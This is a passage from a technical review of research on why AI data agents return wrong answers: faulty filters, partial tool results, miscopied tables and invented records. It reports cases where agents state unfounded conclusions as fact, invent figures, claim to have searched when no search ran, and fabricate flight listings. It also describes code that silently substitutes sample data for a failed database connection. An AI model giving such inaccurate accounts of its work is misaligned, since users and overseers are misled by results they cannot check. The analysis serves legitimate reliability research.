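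*Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that could explore databases and write programs. Each of the 104 questions required data from at least two databases. GPT-5.5 answered 57% correctly on a single attempt, Gemini 3.1 Pro 52% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 48%. Among completed runs with wrong answers, 57% failed because of a faulty implementation, 31% because of a faulty plan and only 11% because the agent chose the wrong data. A language model assigned these causes and agreed exactly with a human reviewer on 20 of 30 runs, so the ranking is more reliable than the percentages. Real users may also leave out details that the agent needs. *BIRD-INTERACT* (2025) required models to work through requests with a simulated user, and GPT-5, now an old model, succeeded in 8.67% of cases in one mode and 17% in the other.

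Many reference answers are also wrong, which is a problem for all scores based on them. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, used an AI agent to flag suspicious examples and had human SQL experts decide which contained errors. They found errors in 263 of 498 examples (52.8%) in BIRD Mini-Dev, a subset of BIRD, and in 76 of 121 (62.8%) in Spider 2.0-Snow. They counted ambiguous questions as errors, as well as wrong queries.

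Some of the annotators had made the same mistake as the shop's agent. In four Spider 2.0-Snow examples, an operation such as a join multiplied the rows, and the reference query didn't remove the duplicates. In four others, a date range ended at midnight at the start of its last day, so the reference query missed almost everything from that day.

To measure the effect on scores, the researchers corrected 48 of 100 randomly chosen BIRD examples and retested 16 systems. CHESS rose from 62% to 81%, while SFT CodeS-15B fell from 56% to 52%. The rankings before and after correction correlated at only 0.32, where 1 would mean the same order. In 12 examples, fixing only the reference query turned CHESS's answer from wrong to right. In five of those, the annotator had forgotten DISTINCT when counting.

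Estimates of the problem's extent differ between audits. *MCI-SQL* (2026) corrected 412 of the 1,534 examples in BIRD's development set, or about 27%, compared with 48% in Jin and Zhu's sample from the same set. Stricter treatment of ambiguity may explain part of the gap.

These errors also affect how to interpret the 90.31% score on Spider 2.0-Snow. A system that was always right would lose points wherever a wrong reference query changed the result, so it could hardly reach 90% if most reference results were wrong. However, Jin and Zhu checked the August 2025 version of the reference answers, which the maintainers updated that October. The high score may therefore reflect better reference answers, better systems or a closer fit to the benchmark's conventions. For instance, in seven of the examples that Jin and Zhu checked, a query had to remove quotation marks to pass, although the question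 didn't include this requirement.

A wrong query can also return a matching result, as with the shop's DISTINCT sum. *SpotIt* (2025) searches for a small artificial database on which two queries that agreed on the benchmark's data give different answers. In one case, the model's query counted two records and the reference query counted one, because only the reference removed duplicates. Execution accuracy can therefore be too low when the reference is wrong and too high when the test data doesn't reveal a difference between the queries.

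### Empty results from a misunderstood filter

An agent can choose the right table and filter and still use a word that doesn't match the values in the source. *Same Data, Different Schemas* (2026) found that text-to-SQL models often write queries that run but return only zeros, nulls or empty results, because the models have too little information about the values stored in the tables. The agent then has to decide whether an empty result means that no matching data exists or that the query was wrong.

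Singh's mock tools had no records behind them, so they couldn't show which replies to an empty result were false. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used live commercial services that did hold the data. In one people-search service, a search for the seniority level "vp" at companies of a certain size found 28,417 people. Changing "vp" to "vice_president" returned zero people, and the response was still marked as a success. When the company size was written with a hyphen instead of a comma, the service ignored the size filter and returned 160,884 people, the same number as with no size filter.

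The researchers then gave twelve models ordinary requests, such as finding engineers at US companies. The service's department filter accepted at least 18 terms, but its description mentioned only "executive". On tasks that required an unlisted term, the models chose one the service didn't accept in all 88 attempts. After the researchers added the full list of terms to the machine-readable description, this happened in none of 89 attempts. The errors therefore came from the incomplete description rather than a general weakness in choosing filters.

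In another experiment, the models received the real response and could call the tool again, for up to four turns. Of 192 runs, 94 ended with zero rows. The agent retried in 11 of these, but never recovered the data. When searching for information security staff, for example, agents tried "security", "cybersecurity" and "infosec", but the service's term was "it". The count of 11 is uncertain because the paper's list of every retry contains only seven.

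In 41% of the 94 runs, the agent wrongly told the user there was nothing to find. In 28% it did so without qualification, as in "There are no people working in engineering roles at US companies." In another 12%, the agent invented a figure, such as 120,000 people working in human resources. The true answers were in the millions.

A reply such as "the search returned no results" would have accurately reported the payload, and the user could still have suspected a problem with the search. In the unqualified replies, the agent treats one empty result as evidence that the source contains nothing relevant, or even that nothing relevant exists.

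Li and colleagues chose filters that they knew agents would misunderstand, so the percentages describe what happens after a misunderstanding, not how often one occurs. They disclose that they are affiliated with Monid, the company whose platform they used to reach the services. Of the 111 clear error messages that followed a bad value for a machine-checkable filter, 110 came from that platform. When the rule appeared only in a written description, bad values failed silently in 44 of 61 cases. This contrast supports their explanation, since software can enforce only the rules it can read.

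A misunderstood filter is harder to notice when the result isn't empty. After two failed searches, one agent dropped the department filter and received 42,619,384 rows covering every profession. In another test, users asked for certified pre-owned cars, but the description listed only "used" and "new". All 23 calls specified "used", and the service returned 21 plausible listings that didn't match the request. Li and colleagues call this a semantic downgrade. Their automatic test couldn't detect it, because the call was valid and the result looked normal.

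### Results that arrive incomplete

A correct query can still produce a wrong answer if only part of the result reaches the agent. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* reports the most direct experiment on this. The experiment applied every compatible fault from a set of nine to each of 30 tasks. Three runs of each combination of task, fault and model gave 2,100 faulted runs across the four agents.

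The partial-data fault returned a plausible fragment of the data, marked as a success. It removed rows from tables, but in some web responses it appears to have changed the numbers instead. Repeating the call didn't restore the data, but every task had another way to get the answer.

| Fault | Fabrication | Honest failure | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
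| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

Agents were much more likely to answer correctly after receiving partial data than after being denied permission, but they were also more than twice as likely to state a wrong answer as fact. In one case, the tool returned only half of the rows, and the agent reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00" when the correct figure was $48,750.

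This is a fabrication under the study's broad definition, but under the definition used here the $32,000 is an approximation, because it is the correct sum of real rows. The agent had no basis for saying "across all rows", and that phrase would stop a reader from asking whether anything was missing.

The 38.3% fabrication rate may understate the danger of damaged data, because only 223 of the 324 runs in the partial-data group had any. The fault took effect in 307 runs, but in 84 of those it changed nothing, for example because the result had only one row. The fabrication rate in the 223 damaged runs would be at most 56%, if all of the roughly 124 fabrications happened there.

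The researchers attribute the result to silent ingestion, and their data on retries fits this explanation. When a call kept visibly failing and the agent retried it three or more times, 82.2% of runs ended in an honest failure and 10.9% in a correct answer. With at most one retry, 34.3% ended in an honest failure and 45.1% in a correct answer. A partial result contains no visible failure to prompt a retry. When the fault returned partial or malformed data, agents retried the call at most once in 554 of 609 runs (91%), and 27.8% of those runs ended in fabrication.

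Repeating the call would not necessarily have helped, since the tool would have returned the same fragment. Only 55 runs included more than one repeat. A different check, such as querying the database for the table's row count, would be more useful.

The test that varied only the payload gives stronger evidence, because the tasks and tools stayed the same. Overall, a misleading fragment produced more than twice as many fabrications as a denial, but the gap differed between models. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 25% of runs with the fragment and in none with the denial. For Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, the rates were 37% and 33%, so it fabricated often even after a plain denial. This suggests that stronger models learn to handle a denial before they learn to doubt a result that looks complete.

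Writing out their reasoning made the agents somewhat less likely to fabricate after receiving partial data. The fabrication rate rose from 38% to 52% when they had to act without it. Instructing the agents to report unavailable data didn't lower the 38% rate (it was 40% with the instruction), because an agent that mistakes a partial table for the full one has no reason to report missing data.

### Does the fault matter more than the model?

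*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* concludes that the type of fault determines how an agent fails more than the model does. Fault type accounts for about 6% of the variation in whether a run ended in fabrication (η² = 0.061), and the model accounts for about 4% (η² = 0.038).

Small values are common for a yes-or-no outcome, because individual runs vary even when the groups have very different rates. The difference between 6.1% for a locked database and 38.3% for partial data is large enough to matter. But the models also differ widely, with DeepSeek-V4 fabricating in 5.5% of all faulted runs and Llama 3.1 8B in 25.9%.

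The comparison also depends heavily on one fault, partial data, which was the most dangerous for every agent tested. Without the partial-data runs, η² recalculated from the published rates is less than 0.01 for fault type and at least 0.04 for the model, so among the other eight faults, the choice of model mattered more than the type of fault.

DeepSeek-V4 shows both effects. It fabricated in about 22 of its 81 partial-data runs and in only about seven of its 444 other runs. Choosing it over the other models would have removed most fabrications after visible errors but left a serious problem with incomplete tables. A different selection of faults or models could change the ranking again, and the four models don't include the strongest ones of 2026.

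### Why a cut ruins a total but often not a lookup

In the benchmark by Sethi and colleagues, cut-off results led to dishonest replies in only 3.5% of cases under the deployment prompt. The difference is probably because that benchmark's questions asked for single values, and the cut removed the value, leaving the agent with nothing to report.

A total behaves differently. In the notation above, a lookup *f*(*z*) has no value when the requested item is missing from *z*, but a sum, count or average has a value for almost any set of rows. An agent that receives the first eight of the shop's ten orders can calculate all of these:

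| Question | From eight rows | From all ten rows |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | €1,250 | €1,487 |
| Number of orders | 8 | 10 |
| Average order | €156.25 | €148.70 |
| Largest order | €310 | €310 |

The eight rows give the right answer for the largest order, but only by luck, since one of the missing orders could have been larger. The agent cannot work out which figures are wrong from those rows alone. It needs other information, such as a row count, a marker for the next page or the fact that order numbers run to 1010.

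Appearance may also matter, because text that breaks off mid-response looks damaged, while five rows out of ten still form a valid table. The two studies used different models and scoring rules, so the gap between 3.5% and 38.3% doesn't measure the effect of the question alone.

An agent can also receive incomplete data when nothing has malfunctioned. In the agent test by Ma and colleagues, the software saved any tool result longer than 10,000 characters to a file, which the agent could then read. Software needs some such limit because large tables won't fit in a context window. The agent therefore has to open the file, or process it with a program, before it can claim to have covered the data.

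### Samples and summaries treated as the whole

An agent with a large table often looks at a few rows, works out a rule and writes a program to apply it to the rest. The program may process every row, but the rule covers only the formats the agent saw or anticipated. Ma and colleagues set up this problem by hiding values in free text and writing them inconsistently. In a dataset of government contracts, for example, the same amount could appear as 1500000, "1.5M" or "one million five hundred thousand dollars". A program that adds up only the amounts it can read would leave the others out of the total.

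The agents relied almost entirely on regular expressions, which are patterns for finding text. Dates in a patent dataset took forms such as "dated 5th March 2019" and "March the 18th, 2019", and no agent wrote a pattern that covered them all. All three agents scored zero on the dataset's three questions, despite five attempts at each. In a cancer dataset, a pattern for "MALE" also matched the end of "FEMALE", so the agent assigned patients the wrong sex.

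Warnings about the data changed how much of it the agents examined. In the contract dataset, random character changes had damaged the identifiers that linked the tables. When a hint mentioned this damage, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 53.5 tool calls per attempt and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 48.9. Without the hint, they averaged 39.4 and 22.7 calls, never discovered the damage and returned wrong answers. Across the whole benchmark, though, removing the hints changed each agent's accuracy by no more than four percentage points, and two of the three agents did slightly better without them. A hint about one problem sometimes led an agent to abandon a correct answer to a question that the problem didn't affect.

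Counting over long text was especially difficult. One dataset contained 95 megabytes of written records about software vulnerabilities, far more than fits in a typical context window. One question was how many distinct vulnerabilities from 2023 met two conditions. The best agent answered 18% of this dataset's questions correctly, compared with 93% for a smaller dataset of book reviews. Size is only one possible reason for the gap, because the vulnerability questions also required specialist knowledge and data from four databases. The benchmark doesn't separate errors caused by partial reading from other errors.

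Summaries can mislead an agent even when they cover every row. One agent had to find the average review rating for books from each decade. Its failed plan averaged each book's reviews and then averaged those results, which gave a book with one review as much weight as a book with hundreds. Suppose one book has a single five-star review and another has 99 three-star reviews. The average of the two book ratings is 4.0, but the average across all 100 reviews is 3.02. The agent can't recover the correct figure from the book averages unless it also has the number of reviews for each book.

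### Approximation with a stated error

Databases also use samples and summaries, and a well-designed method has a known error. HyperLogLog, a standard algorithm for estimating how many different values a column contains, keeps a small set of counters instead of a full list. With *m* counters, its typical relative error is about 1.04/√*m*, or 2.3% for 2,048 counters, so a user can decide in advance whether that is accurate enough.

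For a total, the database can draw rows at random and scale up their average. If a table has *N* rows and a random sample of *n* rows has mean *x̄* and variance *s*², then:

estimated total = *N* × *x̄*

standard error = *N* × √((1 − *n*/*N*) × *s*²/*n*)

The standard error measures how far estimates from repeated samples of the same kind would typically fall from the true total. Suppose a random draw of five of the shop's ten orders picks orders 1001 to 1005. Their mean is €128 and their variance is 2,370, so the estimate is €1,280 with a standard error of about €154. For a sample this small, the usual 95% margin is 2.78 standard errors, or about €427. The resulting range, from €853 to €1,707, contains the true total of €1,487, but its width shows the owner that five orders give only a rough estimate.

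The formula works only if the rows are drawn at random. An agent that reads the first page of a table gets whichever rows the sort order puts first. If the shop's table runs from the smallest order to the largest, the first five rows average €82.40, and the same calculation gives a total of €824 with a margin of about €215. This range is narrower than the first because the small orders are similar in size, and it misses the true total by almost €450 because the sample includes none of the large ones. To give a sound estimate, the agent therefore has to draw the rows at random as well as add a margin. Otherwise, it has to say which rows it read and limit its claim to those.

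## Errors made when the model retypes records

An agent can fetch all the right rows and still miscopy them. If the shop's owner asks to see all ten orders, the model writes out a new table one token (a word, part of a word or a few digits) at a time. It might leave out order 1009, or swap the amounts for orders 1006 (€310) and 1007 (€60).

Software often can't catch these errors. Many agents write records in JSON, a text format for labelled values. Developers can require the output to follow a schema, which lists the required fields and the type of value each can hold. A schema can require every order to have a number and an amount, but it doesn't specify which amount belongs to order 1006. The swapped amounts would pass, and they would still add up to €1,487.

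Long tables give the model more chances to go wrong. As an illustration, suppose a model copies each field correctly with probability *q*, and errors are independent. The chance of a perfect table with *F* fields is then:

P(perfect) = *q*^*F*

A table with 74 rows of 15 fields has 1,110 fields. If the model retypes each field with 99.9% accuracy, only about 33% of such tables would have no errors, compared with 93% of tables with five rows.

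### How models copy long lists

In *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*, Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested copying with little else in the task. They gave 11 models lists of long decimal numbers and asked for Python code that contained every number exactly. The output was perfect in 41% of the 2,200 runs with 100 numbers and in none of the 4,400 runs with 300 or 500 numbers.

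The strongest model, gpt-oss-120b, copied all the numbers from a list of 100 in every run, but on average it copied only 73.9% of a list of 300 and 35.9% of a list of 500. Its accuracy per number fell as the list grew, which is worse than the formula predicts for a fixed *q*. A limit on output length may explain some of this, as Haque and colleagues acknowledge, because even the best run with 500 numbers contained only 271.

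Newer and stronger models also make copying errors. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro on copying strings made up of two symbols and on turning lists of 200 to 500 measurements into Python lists. All three models failed on a substantial share of the inputs, and their accuracy often fell well below 50% on longer ones.

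Wen and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can copy. It can track its position, writing the 41st item by looking up the 41st item in the input, or it can match context, finding the place in the input that resembles what it has just written and continuing from there. Matching is easier for a model to learn, but it fails when several places look alike. To test this, they repeated a short block of symbols up to a length of 1,000 and randomly changed some of the symbols. Copying was less accurate when fewer symbols had been changed. They also trained a small model and found a mixture of the two methods in its attention patterns, which show the parts of the input the model uses at each step. For the commercial models, the explanation remains a conjecture.

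If models copy by matching on the words they have just written, that could explain why rows go missing from tables. Several of a shop's orders might end with "card, Dublin, delivered". After writing one of them, the model could continue from a later order and skip the ones in between. *Copying Under Repetition* (2026) gives extreme examples. When Qwen3.5 had to copy 300 identical characters, it wrote too many in one case, too few in another and nothing in a third.

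Both studies deliberately used repetitive inputs, so their results don't give an error rate for ordinary tables. But *When Copying Is Hard* (2026) also found frequent errors in passages from contracts, scientific papers and code, where models departed from the original wording or failed to stop at the right place.

### Two ways to deliver the same flights

The most direct evidence about agents comes from *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count* (Hoang, 2026), which compares two versions of an agent that finds flights people can book with loyalty points. Hoang works for AwardWise, the company that runs the agent. The experiment replayed saved results from real searches, so both versions worked from the same data.

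In the first version, the search results enter the model's context. When the user follows up with "only morning departures", the model picks the flights that qualify and writes out each one. In the second version, which AwardWise has deployed, the rows stay in the software's memory, and the model only translates the request into filter settings. Ordinary code then selects the rows and sends them to the user's screen as typed data, so the model never writes them. Hoang calls the first design SYNTHESIS and the second BYPASS, referred to here as "retyped" and "direct".

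Agents are commonly designed so that the model retypes records. Hoang read the documentation of six agent frameworks in July 2026 and found none that sent tool data directly to the screen by default. Some developers keep data away from the model for other reasons. *Solving Context Window Overflow in AI Agents* (2025) describes a system that gives the model short identifiers in place of large tool results because the full results wouldn't fit in its context.

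Hoang wrote 24 dialogues and ran each three times per design with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which gave 339 scored turns for each design. The scoring program matched the agent's rows to the correct rows by flight number, date and booking source, then compared up to 15 fields per row:

fidelity = matching fields / compared fields, if the number of rows is right

fidelity = 0, if the number of rows is wrong

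A turn counted as correct only if its fidelity was 1. The direct design got 92.3% of turns right (313 of 339) and the retyped design got 45.7% (155 of 339), a gap of 46.6 percentage points (confidence interval 35.7 to 57.1). The direct design did better in 22 of the 24 dialogues.

The direct design can still fail when the model misinterprets a request. In 22 of the design's 26 failed turns, the model chose the wrong filter settings, so the user saw real flights that didn't match the request.

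### Separating size from content and position

Hoang attributes the gap to the size of the table. In one test, searches for different dates on the same route returned tables of different sizes. Between Frankfurt and Bangkok, the design in which the model retypes records got 92% of turns right with 9 rows, 0% with 74 and 8% with 194. But the flights also differed by date, and the larger tables might have contained more awkward itineraries.

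A second test removed most of that uncertainty. For each of six routes, Hoang used one fixed table and gave the model only its first 5, 10, 25, 50 or 100 rows. The request was always "only afternoon departures". Each measured percentage is based on 18 runs.

| Rows delivered | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, measured | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Retyped, measured | 83% | 72% | 44% | 39% | 6% |
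| Retyped, if every row carried the same risk | 83% | 69% | 40% | 16% | 3% |

The last line extrapolates from the measured 83% at five rows, assuming the model is equally likely to handle each row correctly. That probability would be about 96.4% per row. The measurements fit this fairly well except at 50 rows, where the model did better than predicted. A small, constant risk of error per row could therefore account for most of the fall in accuracy.

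Hoang tested whether large tables also do badly because they appear late in a conversation, when the context is already full, and found no detectable effect of position overall. The test used a Latin square, an arrangement in which every condition appears once in every position, so tables of about 10, 70 and 185 rows each took a turn in first, second and third place in a dialogue. In first place, the retyped design scored 92%, 33% and 0% for the three sizes.

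In the same test, accuracy on the small tables fell from 92% when they came first to 75% when they came second and 58% when they came third. Each figure comes from about 12 turns, so the drop could be chance, but position may have a modest effect. It can't be the main cause of the failures, however. Hoang also put an identical 16-row table into the dialogues of the date-based test. In the dialogues where the retyped design had scored zero on a 194-row table, it still got nine of ten turns on the 16-row table right.

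### Stronger models and the cost of a correct answer

Hoang repeated the test on four models with increasing numbers of rows from a single 198-row table, using six runs per size. The design in which the model retypes records collapsed at fewer than 10 rows with GPT-4o-mini, between 10 and 25 rows with Claude Haiku 4.5 and between 50 and 100 rows with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Pro declined more gradually, from a perfect score up to 25 rows to 83% at 50 rows, 67% at 100 and 50% at 198.

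These thresholds are rough, because they also depend on the route. Across the six routes, Gemini 2.5 Flash had already fallen to 44% at 25 rows. The results from the full set of dialogues rest on more data:

| Model | Retyped | Direct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 17.4% | 67.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27.1% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.7% | 92.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.0% | 92.6% |

A stronger model narrows the gap, and none of these four was a leading model by late 2026. Current models would probably handle larger tables, but Wen and colleagues found errors in GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggests that current models have limits too.

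Retyping is also slow and expensive, since the model has to generate every row. The average turn took 31.7 seconds in the retyped design and 4.9 seconds in the direct one. For tables of more than 100 rows, Hoang reports a cost of $2.53 per correct answer when the model retyped the rows and about $0.012 when it didn't. This 200-fold difference is only a rough figure, because the retyped design produced a single correct answer in that size range, and one more would have halved its cost per correct answer. On the 198-row table, Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct answers cost $0.67 each.

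### Missing rows and the strict score

Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly left out whole rows, whereas the illustration with 1,110 fields assumed that models alter individual values. Hoang found that in 96 of the 99 failed turns from the date-based size test, almost every field in the delivered rows was correct. In one case, the model wrote 55 of the 74 required rows, all accurately. Altered identifiers were rarer, appearing in 25 of 943 turns, for example when flight BR62 became BR68. The model invented whole flights only when the requested table was missing from its context, as in a dialogue where the search never ran.

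Some of the other models' low scores reflect errors that a user or a program would notice. GPT-4o-mini often wrote broken JSON, which software can reject. Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes left out the table, although its written summary gave the correct number of flights.

The scoring rule makes the gap look as wide as possible because an answer missing one of 74 rows scores zero, the same as an empty answer. Without that rule, average fidelity is 98.2% for the direct design and 82.7% for the design in which the model retypes the records, a gap of 15.5 points.

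The softer score has the opposite fault. It compares only the rows that the agent delivered, so the answer with 55 of 74 rows gets full marks. The missing 19 may not matter to someone who wants a few good options, but they could badly mislead someone who wants the cheapest flight or a total. The share of required rows that arrive intact, 74% here, would describe the damage better than either score.

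The strict rule can also pass a table that has the right number of rows but the wrong flights. When Hoang rescored the turns to exclude such cases, the retyped design's result fell slightly and the direct design's barely changed.

### Does one error lead to the next?

Before testing it, Hoang registered a prediction that errors would build up faster with each turn than independent errors would. If every turn fails with probability *p*, the chance of at least one failure in *n* turns is:

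P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The retyped design failed on 56.9% of first turns. If each turn failed independently at that rate, the chance of at least one failure would be 81% by the second turn and 92% by the third. This leaves almost no room to detect failures accumulating faster, and the test found no sign that they did. The failure rate also didn't rise with depth. It was 57%, 58%, 60%, 39% and 55% from the first scored turn to the fifth.

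Failures tended to follow one another. The retyped design failed 71.9% of the time after a failed turn, compared with 31.4% after a correct one. This is consistent with the result of the first test. When failures cluster in some dialogues, more of the others have none, so the chance of at least one failure drops below the baseline, by 15 to 22 points in Hoang's data.

Hoang also reports that the number of failures per dialogue was 0.95 times what independence predicts. If that ratio compares averages, it does not measure whether failures cluster. When two turns each fail half the time, a dialogue averages one failure whether the failures occur together or separately.

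Errors could cluster because the model reuses its own faulty output. After writing 55 of the 74 rows in the earlier example, the model had to pick out the afternoon flights. There were 11, but it returned 45, which Hoang attributes to both the faulty table and a misapplied filter. Errors could also cluster because some dialogues are harder than others. A large table tends to stay large from one turn to the next, and the comparison of 71.9% with 31.4% doesn't hold table size constant.

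Hoang traced individual failures and found that 53 of 177 (30%) were consistent with the model having filtered one of its earlier answers. The 53 include ambiguous cases, so at least 70% of the failures were new errors. In the direct design, the code starts from the stored rows every time, so there is no model-written table to reuse.

Other research makes the first cause plausible. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) reports that models make more mistakes when their context contains their own earlier mistakes. Larger models had the same problem, but letting a model reason before answering reduced it. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect within single answers. After misquoting a table, a model often repeated the error, relying on its own text more than on the table.

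### What else could explain the gap

The two designs differ in more than retyping. In the retyped design, the model also has to remember the data from turn to turn and apply the filters itself, so it may leave out a flight because it misjudged the departure time. Hoang didn't run the cleaner comparison, in which code selects the rows and the model only writes them out. The test with growing tables scored only the first follow-up in each dialogue, which rules out problems inherited from earlier answers, but it doesn't separate errors in reading, filtering and writing.

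Even when a model only has to read data, the task gets harder as the data gets longer. *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (2025) asked models questions about JSON payloads. As the payloads grew from 10,000 to 80,000 tokens, the rate of exactly correct answers fell by 7% for GPT-4o and by 91% for Mistral-large, both now old models.

The copying tests by Haque and Wen suggest that a model can also make errors in retyping records when it doesn't have to filter them. Hoang's *Structured Hallucination in Tool-Using Agents*, an earlier study of the same travel agent, gave the model a list of flights and a fixed instruction to present them. Average fidelity was only 0.87 to 0.89 across three output formats. Retyping is therefore a source of error, but its share of the 46.6-point gap is unknown.

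Hoang's employer runs the system that won, and an AI assistant wrote much of the paper's text and code. The correct answers also came from the direct design's filter code, so a bug in that code could count only against the retyped design. Hoang worked out the expected row counts by hand as a check, but nobody has yet written a separate version of the filter, a safeguard the paper says is missing.

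Corrections made during the study changed the results substantially. In one group of dialogues, the retyped design initially led 59% to 52%. After Hoang fixed three errors in the reference answers and the scripts, the direct design led 100% to 48%. On the 19 dialogues that stayed comparable, all the fixes widened the direct design's lead from 33.7 to 49.6 points, partly because the retyped design's score dropped six points for reasons Hoang couldn't explain. The direct design was already well ahead on those dialogues before the fixes, so its advantage there doesn't depend on them, although its exact size does.

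### Valid output with wrong values

Independent studies have also found that output can follow a schema and still contain wrong values. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on extracting facts from documents and transcripts into JSON. GPT-5.4 followed the schema in 99.3% of its responses but got only 79.8% of the values right. On ordinary text, the best model got 83.0% of the values right.

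These figures overstate copying errors. The models had to find the facts in prose first, and the scoring counted "United States" as wrong where the reference answer was "American". A correct list in a different order also lost points.

*Right Values, Wrong Places* (2026) describes errors more like the shop's swapped amounts. Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B had to write out 48, 64 or 96 logistics records as JSON. All 576 outputs were valid JSON and none ended early, yet some assigned values to the wrong record or left records out. An output could have high accuracy across individual fields even if a few records were entirely wrong.

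Models also misread tables when they only need a few values from them. Yang and colleagues looked for misquoted or omitted table values in answers from nine models, most of them small. On one set of questions, such errors appeared in 5.7% of responses from gpt-oss-20b and 46.5% of those from Llama 4 Scout, the lowest and highest rates. Telling Qwen3-8B not to omit, misquote or invent anything lowered its error rate only from 14.0% to 12.5%. Almost half of Qwen3-8B's faulty responses still reached the right final answer, so checking only the final answers would have missed those errors. Another model judged the responses, and a manual check put its accuracy at about 93%.

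Forcing a model to follow a schema can increase the number of correctly formatted but wrong answers. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) compared asking for JSON in the prompt with using software that blocks any token the schema doesn't allow. Across three very small models, with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, blocking tokens raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100%. But the share of outputs that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%, and the share of correct answers fell from 19.7% to 11.0%.

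Part of that increase comes from answers that were already wrong and only became valid. A second test avoids this problem because its output was always valid. In that test, one of the models created 91.5% of calendar entries correctly when the prompt asked for JSON and 48.0% when the software enforced the schema. One entry listed a 30-minute meeting as 180 minutes, which a calendar program would accept.

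Larger models may not lose accuracy this way. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) made a similar comparison with agents that take orders. It found that 83.0% of gpt-oss-120b's outputs had the right meaning when the prompt asked for JSON and 81.3% when a schema applied, a difference that could easily be chance.

Very long outputs often fail in ways software can detect. *ExtractBench* (2026) tested extraction from documents and found that total output length predicted difficulty better than the number of fields in the schema. Many of the failures were empty responses or broken JSON, including 31 cases in which a stray comma made the output unreadable to a strict parser. A program can report an error when it rejects such output, but a valid table with only 55 of its 74 rows reaches the user without one.

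## Made-up records and datasets that stand in for the source

Most of the flights in the miscopied tables were real. But in some runs of Hoang's experiment, the flight search never started, and the model wrote a table of flights anyway. Such a table is a synthetic substitute because it replaces real records without the user's agreement.

A single invented value is easier to expose than a set of invented records. If an agent tells a shop owner that revenue was €1,642, she can ask which orders make up that figure, and the agent has nothing to show her. If the agent had invented ten orders, it could show her those, and adding them up would not reveal that they were made up.

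Sample orders that the owner requested don't count as a synthetic substitute, but openly labelled placeholders that she didn't request are less clear-cut. An agent that can't reach the database might fill her dashboard with sample orders under the heading "Sample data: database unreachable". She won't mistake them for sales, but the label has to stay with the data. If the agent mentions the samples only in a chat message or a code comment, they are a synthetic substitute to a colleague who opens the dashboard next week and sees ten ordinary orders.

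### Invented flights after a search that never ran

In one of Hoang's dialogues, the user asked for flights from New York to London that could be booked with points. An automatic check found the request complete and ready to search, but the agent never called the component that runs the search. The saved results held 74 flights, and none of them reached the model. The conversation continued as follows:

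| User's request | Flights in the correct answer | Flights shown |
|---|---|---|
| "less than 30k points" | 23 | 2 |
| "morning departures" | 6 | The same 2 |
| "Actually, up to 87,499 points is fine!" | 44 | 5 |
| "cheapest one" | 1 | 1 |

The two flights were UA123 for 25,000 points and DL789 for 28,000. Neither flight number appears in the saved results, and the model gave the booking programmes names that the real system doesn't use. It made no tool call before presenting the flights. When the user raised the limit, it added BA456 for 35,000 points, VS101 for 40,000 and AA200 for 80,000.

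All three new prices fall between the old limit and the new one, so the longer list is consistent with the shorter one. To the user, it would look as if a working search had returned more results for a bigger budget.

In a similar run, for flights from London to Rome, the model explicitly claimed to have searched. The user asked for flights under 10,800 points, and the model replied, "I found 2 award flights for less than 10,800 points." It listed one at 10,000 points and one at 9,500. The source had 27 flights under the limit, all at 7,500 points, so a traveller who trusted the answer would have overestimated the price. The model then spent five more turns filtering, sorting and repeating its two invented flights.

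The search could also fail to start in the direct design, where code fills the table from stored rows. When that happened, there were no stored rows to show, so the user saw an empty table and had a reason to try again.

Hoang traces the missing searches to how each design instructed the model. The retyped design required answers in a fixed format, and the model sometimes announced a search in that format instead of calling the search tool. In the direct design, worked examples in the prompt taught the model to answer rather than search. Before repairs, the search failed to start on 21.2% of search turns in the retyped design and 5.2% in the direct one. After repairs, the rates in the main set of dialogues were 9.7% and 0.0%.

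To find out when the model invents whole tables, Hoang checked 1,306 turns in which the retyped design produced output, from runs before and after the repairs. In 31 of them, the model had received no search results. In five others, it had received only cash fares when the user wanted flights bookable with points. Every table invented from nothing came from a turn where the requested data was missing. The tables invented without any search results were short, averaging between 1.4 and 2.1 rows. Their length could help the system's maintainers spot them, but it wouldn't help a user, since a real search can also return two flights.

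Repairing the prompt made the search run more often, but the model could still invent flights when the search didn't run. Hoang writes that the repairs removed the fabrication, yet 19 of the 31 turns with no search results came after the repairs. The check covered only turns with output, so it doesn't show how often the model returned no flights when the search gave it none.

### Programs that fall back on sample data

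A program can make the same substitution without a model being involved at the time. Suppose a coding agent writes the shop's revenue script like this:

```python
try:
    orders = load_orders_from_database()
except ConnectionError:
    orders = SAMPLE_ORDERS

print("Total revenue:", sum(o["amount_paid"] for o in orders))
```

When the database is available, the script prints the correct total, €1,487. If the connection fails, the script discards the database's error message and prints the total of the sample orders in the same format, so the output doesn't show that anything went wrong.

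The agent may have had a good reason to write the fallback to made-up records, since it lets the rest of the script be tested without a live database. The fallback becomes a problem when it stays in the finished program. The connection might first fail six months later, when the owner runs the script herself. An instruction to report failures honestly wouldn't help then, because the agent is no longer running.

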